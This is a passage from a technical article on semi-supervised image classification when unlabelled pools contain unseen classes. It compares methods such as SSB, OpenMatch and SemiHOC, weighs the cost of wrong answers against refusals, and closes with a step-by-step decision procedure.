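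*SSB* (Fan, Kukleva and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. It compares a filter based on OpenMatch's detector with FixMatch's confidence threshold of 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The six animal classes are seen, with 25 labels each, and the four vehicle classes are unseen.

| Rule | Purity | Share of seen-class images kept | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95.17% | 0.47% | 47.20% |
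| Confidence above 0.95 | 58.30% | 92.14% | 91.65% |

The detector kept only about 140 of the 30,000 animal images. The confidence rule hardly filtered, since animals already made up about 60% of the pool. When the researchers used the true labels to remove the vehicles that had passed the confidence rule, accuracy fell from 91.65% to 88.28%, so the vehicles seem to have helped.

These results come from one data split, and a detector that rejects nearly everything is weak evidence of how a moderate filter would perform. Fan and colleagues did test a detector with a threshold tuned to keep about as many animals as the confidence rule, and it reached 86.53%. But they report the same figure for its purity, which should be about 97% based on their other numbers, so at least one number in that comparison must be wrong.

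The best threshold also depends on the mismatch ratio, which may change if the developer repeats the crawl. Guo, Jia and colleagues describe two measures that account for this. *Expected accuracy* is a method's average accuracy over the mismatch ratios the developer considers likely, and *worst-case accuracy* is its lowest accuracy at any ratio. Suppose a loose threshold gives 88%, 84% and 71% accuracy at mismatch ratios of 20%, 40% and 60%, and a strict one gives 84%, 83% and 80%. The loose threshold is better for a pool known to have a ratio of 40%. The strict one has the higher worst-case accuracy, 80% to 71%, and if all three ratios are equally likely, it also has the higher expected accuracy, 82.3% to 81.0%.

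### The cost of errors in use

Suppose two trained classifiers each receive 1,000 photographs, 950 from seen classes and 50 from unseen ones. A classifier "accepts" an unseen-class photograph if it assigns the photograph to a seen class instead of giving no label.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 950 seen-class photographs, counting wrong refusals | 76 | 95 |
| Closed-set accuracy | 92% | 90% |
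| Unseen-class photographs accepted, out of 50 | 40 | 10 |

A developer who looks only at closed-set accuracy would choose A. To include the other errors, the developer can count each accepted unseen-class photograph as $r$ ordinary errors. The totals are $76+40r$ for A and $95+10r$ for B, so B has the lower total when $30r > 19$, or when $r$ exceeds about 0.63. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the totals are 116 for A and 105 for B. If naming a known disease for an unknown one is five times as bad as confusing two known diseases, they are 276 for A and 145 for B.

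The break-even value depends on how often unseen classes turn up. Let $q$ be their share of the photographs, $e$ a model's error rate on seen classes, and $a$ the share of unseen-class photographs it accepts. Then B is cheaper when

$$r > \frac{(1-q)\,(e_B-e_A)}{q\,(a_A-a_B)}.$$

With $q = 5\%$ this gives 0.63. With $q = 1\%$ it gives 3.3, so B is worth choosing only if accepting an unseen-class photograph is more than 3.3 times as bad as an ordinary error. Here $q$ is the share of unseen-class photographs among those that users will submit, which may differ greatly from the pool's mismatch ratio.

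Refusals add to the total too, because someone has to review each refused photograph. Suppose 35 of B's 95 errors are wrong refusals and none of A's are. B then refuses 75 photographs, including the 40 unseen-class ones it rightly refuses, and A refuses 10. If a review counts a fifth as much as an ordinary error, the totals are $75+10r$ for B and $78+40r$ for A, so B's is lower for any $r$. If a review counts as much as an error, the totals are $135+10r$ for B and $86+40r$ for A, and B's is lower only when $r$ exceeds 1.63.

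### Measures of refusal

Open-set balanced accuracy does count accepted unseen-class photographs as errors. But because "unknown" is only one class in the average, the number of seen classes can change how the measure ranks two models. If each model is equally accurate on every seen class, then with six seen classes A scores $(6\times 0.92+0.2)/7 = 81.7\%$ and B scores $(6\times 0.90+0.8)/7 = 88.6\%$. The models tie at 30 seen classes, and with 50, A scores 90.6% and B 89.8%, although neither model's error rates have changed. Reporting the two error rates separately, at the threshold the classifier will use, avoids this problem and lets the developer combine them with weights that suit the application.

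Estimating the acceptance rate precisely requires a reasonably large test set. If B accepts 10 of 50 unseen-class photographs, its estimated rate is 20% with a standard error of 5.7 points. With 500 such photographs, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points.

### Unseen classes that the pool lacks

Most experiments test refusal on the same unseen classes that occurred in the pool. Users may also submit examples of other unseen classes, such as a raccoon when the pool contained foxes and trucks. *SSB* therefore tests refusal separately on unseen classes that occurred in the pool and on those that did not.

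The method trains a classifier and a detector on top of the same backbone. The classifier uses FixMatch's confidence rule, so it trains on some vehicles with animal pseudo-labels. The detector has a yes-or-no output for each seen class, as in OpenMatch. The classifier and detector each pass the features through their own small two-layer network, which lets the detector keep vehicles and animals apart even while the classifier mixes them. Adding these layers raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.95, averaged over both kinds of unseen class.

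*Pseudo-negative mining* gives the detector more examples of what to reject. If the "dog" output is below 0.01 for an unlabelled image, the detector trains on that image as "not a dog". An image can be a negative example for several classes at once, even if its true class is unknown.

The next table gives the AUROCs reported in *SSB* with 25 labels per class. In each cell, the first number is for unseen classes in the pool and the second is for unseen classes absent from it. Here, SSB trains its classifier with FixMatch.

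| Seen and unseen classes | FixMatch | MTCF | OpenMatch | SSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.37, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.99, 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 and 45 | 0.54, 0.73 | 0.77, 0.66 | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 and 20 | 0.41, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.73 |

The methods with detectors did better on unseen classes that appeared in the pool than on those that did not. In the last row, SSB's AUROC fell by 17 points between the two tests, and its lead over FixMatch almost disappeared. The paper's main results average the two tests, which gives 0.82 in that row and hides the gap. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is large and attribute it to overfitting.

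FixMatch shows the opposite pattern. It separated animals fairly well from classes absent from its unlabelled pool, but did worse than chance at separating them from the vehicles in that pool. This is consistent with repeated pseudo-labels making the network confident that a vehicle is an animal. The problem would not have shown up in closed-set accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 91.94% for FixMatch and 91.74% for SSB.

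An ablation suggests why success at detecting unseen classes in the unlabelled pool may not carry over to classes absent from it. On one CIFAR-10 split, pseudo-negative mining raised the AUROC for the vehicles in the pool from 0.898 to 0.992 but left the AUROC for absent classes at 0.90. The mining gave the detector thousands of vehicle images and no examples of other unseen classes. The detector seems to have learned to recognise vehicles, which is easier than recognising anything outside the six animal classes.

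The comparison between the two tests is imperfect because they differ in more than whether the classes were in the pool. The vehicles came from CIFAR-10, while the absent classes came from other collections, including SVHN's house numbers and LSUN's scenes. An unfamiliar image source can make detection easier. A class from another collection can also be wrongly labelled as unseen. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand point out that some benchmarks count Tiny ImageNet's dogs as unseen even when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10's dogs.

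The developer of the animal classifier can run a cleaner test with the hand-sorted photographs by training one classifier on a pool with foxes but no raccoons and another on a pool with raccoons but no foxes, then testing both on both animals. All the photographs come from the same crawl. A drop in detection when an animal is missing from the pool estimates how much the detector relies on having that animal in its training data.

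### Evidence where mistakes are costly

Medical papers often describe the danger of unseen classes without measuring it. *Centralized Space Learning for open-set computer-aided diagnosis* warns in its introduction that classifying an unknown disease as a known one may delay treatment. The warning is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such delays happen.

In *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning for Long-Tailed Medical Datasets*, Kareem, Lahoud and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on two collections of skin lesion photographs, ISIC2018 and ISIC2019, and on microscope images of tissue. For ISIC2018, they treated five of the seven lesion types as seen classes, kept the labels for 25% of the images in those classes, and used the whole dataset as the unlabelled pool. Their own method resembles IOMatch, with additions intended to protect rare classes. The table gives accuracy on seen and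 unseen classes separately.

| Test images | MixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch | Kareem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2018, seen classes | 82.94% | 79.12% | 82.70% | 84.08% |
| ISIC2018, unseen classes | Not reported | 9.94% | 36.75% | 41.16% |
| ISIC2019, seen classes | 77.17% | 76.62% | 77.22% | 79.16% |
| ISIC2019, unseen classes | Not reported | 11.31% | 40.10% | 40.90% |

The paper's only definition of accuracy on unseen classes is performance on the open-set data. If this means the share of unseen lesions that the classifier labels as unknown, even the best method missed about 59% of them. On ISIC2018, MixMatch has slightly higher closed-set accuracy than IOMatch, but ordinary MixMatch cannot reject an input, so it labels every unseen lesion as a known type. On the tissue images, OpenMatch similarly reached 68.31% accuracy on seen classes but 14.32% on unseen ones.

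The two unseen lesion types in ISIC2018 may be hard to recognise. Even a network trained with labels for every image of all seven types reached only 43.80% on them, and the best method came close to that. It is also unclear how much the unlabelled pool helped. The paper gives a "lower bound" of 82.60% on the seen lesions, which might be the labelled-only baseline, but its table lists that run as semi-supervised. If the run used only labelled images, OpenMatch lowered accuracy by more than three points.

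*Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* (2021) reports a larger loss of accuracy, almost 30% under strong mismatch, for a classifier of chest X-rays. It attributes the loss to differences between the labelled and unlabelled datasets. Such differences can arise when hospitals use different scanners or treat different patients. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious with unsorted medical data in general, but the loss can't be attributed to unseen classes.

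A pool with unknown diseases can also be useful. *Detection of unknown strawberry diseases based on OpenMatch and two-head network* reports training on 2,659 images that included healthy plant parts and unknown diseases. Adding FixMatch to OpenMatch raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.0% and AUROC from 0.944 to 0.951. Adding a contrastive loss as well raised them to 92.2% and 0.971. These runs compare ways of using the images, so they don't measure the gain over training on labels alone.

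These experiments measured error rates, but none followed what happened to patients or crops after a wrong answer. A hospital would still have to judge how serious each kind of error is.

### Unequal gains across classes and groups

An average can hide harm to part of the population even when the pool has no unseen classes. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, define a *benefit ratio* for any group of test examples:

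$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}}-a_{\text{labels}}}{a_{\text{ideal}}-a_{\text{labels}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{labels}}$ is the group's accuracy with the labelled-only baseline, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is its accuracy after semi-supervised training, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is its accuracy if every training example had a true label. Suppose accuracy on horses is 80% with labels alone, 88% with the pool and 90% with full labelling. The benefit ratio for horses is then 0.8. If accuracy on dogs falls from 50% to 46%, and the ideal is 80%, the ratio for dogs is −0.13. The pool has raised average accuracy but made the classifier worse on dogs.

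Groups that started with high accuracy tended to gain more. Groups that the labelled-only baseline classifies well get mostly correct pseudo-labels, while those it classifies badly get many wrong ones, which training then reinforces. Zhu and colleagues also trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy on the five finer classes within each, which the classifier was not trained to distinguish. Some of these finer classes had negative ratios.

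They ran a similar test on online comments, which a classifier had to label as toxic or not. The table splits comments that mention Asian, Black, Latin or white identities into toxic and non-toxic ones, which gives eight groups.

| Training data | Groups with a negative ratio | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| 400 labels, labelled set balanced | 2 | −0.11 | 0.34 |
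| 400 labels, labelled set and pool balanced | 1 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| 800 labels, labelled set and pool balanced | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Balancing the data and adding labels seem to help, but many of the ratios are simple fractions, such as −2/27, the lowest in the third row. This suggests some groups had few test comments, so a couple of answers could change a ratio's sign.

*The Rich Get Richer* drew its labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution, so it did not test unseen classes. Unseen classes could make the inequality worse, because they should do the most harm to the seen classes they resemble. Unseen foxes, for example, should reduce accuracy on dogs more than on horses. A refusal threshold can also make the inequality worse, since a classifier with low confidence on a rare class will refuse more of its members. Fan and colleagues expect their method to have trouble telling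 rare seen classes from unseen ones. A developer should therefore compare accuracy and wrong refusals with the labelled-only baseline for every class, and for any group of people the classifier affects.

### Asking, refusing or giving a broader answer

A person can label some of the uncertain photographs in the pool. In the worked example, the best candidates are the 3,100 photographs between the loose and strict thresholds. A random 200 of them would contain about 103 from seen classes and 97 from unseen ones. The seen-class photographs provide hard examples with true labels, which the labelled set probably lacks, and the unseen-class ones can go into the test of refusal. Labelling all 200 takes about half an hour at ten seconds each. A specialist who needs two minutes for each medical scan would spend nearly seven hours on 200 scans, so the choice depends on how long each label takes.

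In use, the classifier can weigh an answer against a referral for each photograph. Let $u$ be the probability that it shows an unseen class, $p$ the probability that the classifier's answer is right if the class is a seen one, and $d$ the cost of a referral, measured in ordinary errors. The classifier should answer when

$$(1-u)(1-p)+u\,r < d.$$

With $u = 0.1$, $p = 0.95$ and $r = 5$, the left side is 0.545. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, referring is then much better than answering. With $r = 0.5$, the left side is 0.095 and the classifier should answer. The rule needs a reliable estimate of $u$, and the SSB results suggest that these estimates are least reliable for classes that were absent from the pool.

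A broader category is sometimes more useful than a refusal to classify. For a fox, "some kind of canine" is correct and more informative than "unknown". In January 2026, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand introduced SemiHOC, which arranges the seen classes as the leaves of a tree and assigns unseen classes to the branching points above them.

Ordinary pseudo-labels don't work well in such a tree. The researchers found no relation between confidence and accuracy for predictions at the branching points. SemiHOC instead adds up the probabilities of a branching point and everything below it. If a fox gets 0.55 for "dog", 0.42 for "other canine" and 0.03 for everything else, the total for the canine branch is 0.97. That exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so the network trains on the fox as a canine, without a more specific label.

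As training continues, the network tends to assign unseen-class images labels too far down the tree, so that a fox, for example, is labelled a dog. Wallin and colleagues noticed that correct labels mostly arrive early and wrong ones in later waves. Their method, *age-gating*, stops assigning new labels at a branching point once the first wave has subsided. In one test on iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, suitable settings kept about 80% of label assignments and about 10% of the wrong ones.

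Each method's score is the average number of steps in the tree between its answer and the correct one, so lower is better. The next table shows results on iNaturalist19 for seen and unseen classes, with 50 labels per class.

| Training | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| FixMatch-style pseudo-labels | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
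| SemiHOC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The FixMatch-style method improved the answers on seen classes but worsened them on unseen ones, while SemiHOC improved both. With 20 labels per class, SemiHOC's average was 0.69 (lower is better), compared with 0.76 for training on the labels alone and 0.71 for a network trained with labels for every seen-class image. The gains on a collection of birds were smaller, for example from 0.87 to 0.84 with 20 labels.

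Wallin and colleagues note that the approach needs a meaningful tree whose categories correspond to visible features. Foxes and dogs belong to the same biological family and look alike, but two skin lesions that look alike may need opposite treatments, and a broad answer covering both would not help a doctor choose. The test set also contained the same unseen classes as the pool, so SemiHOC has not been tested on classes absent from the pool, as in *SSB*'s second test.

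### An order of decisions

A practitioner can avoid wasted work by settling the costs first and leaving elaborate methods until late.

1. **Set the costs.** Estimate how often unseen classes will appear in use, what a wrong seen-class answer to one of them costs, and what a referral costs. If unseen classes will almost never appear, closed-set accuracy may be enough.
2. **Sort a random sample of the pool.** Use it to estimate the mismatch ratio and to collect test photographs of unseen classes. Keep some kinds of unseen class entirely out of training.
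3. **Train the labelled-only baseline,** with a pretrained network if one is available, and give it a refusal threshold. If its total cost is already acceptable, leave the pool out.
4. **Price more labels.** If labelling a few hundred hard photographs costs less than developing a semi-supervised method, do that first and retrain the baseline.
5. **Run the three-arm test** with one standard method and one that can refuse. Build a filter only if the cleaned pool clearly beats the full one.
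6. **Set the training threshold by validation results.** Check which seen-class photographs it discards, and prefer a looser threshold if they are mostly hard examples with correct pseudo-labels.
7. **Set the refusal threshold by total cost,** using validation photographs of both seen and unseen classes. Use a broader category where it would change what the user does next.
8. **Compare the result with the baseline on untouched photographs,** class by class and group by group, with unseen classes from the pool and absent from it in separate tests. Keep the baseline if the semi-supervised classifier does not have a lower total cost.
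9. **Review a sample of answers and refusals after release.** If one unseen class keeps turning up, label some examples and make it a seen class.
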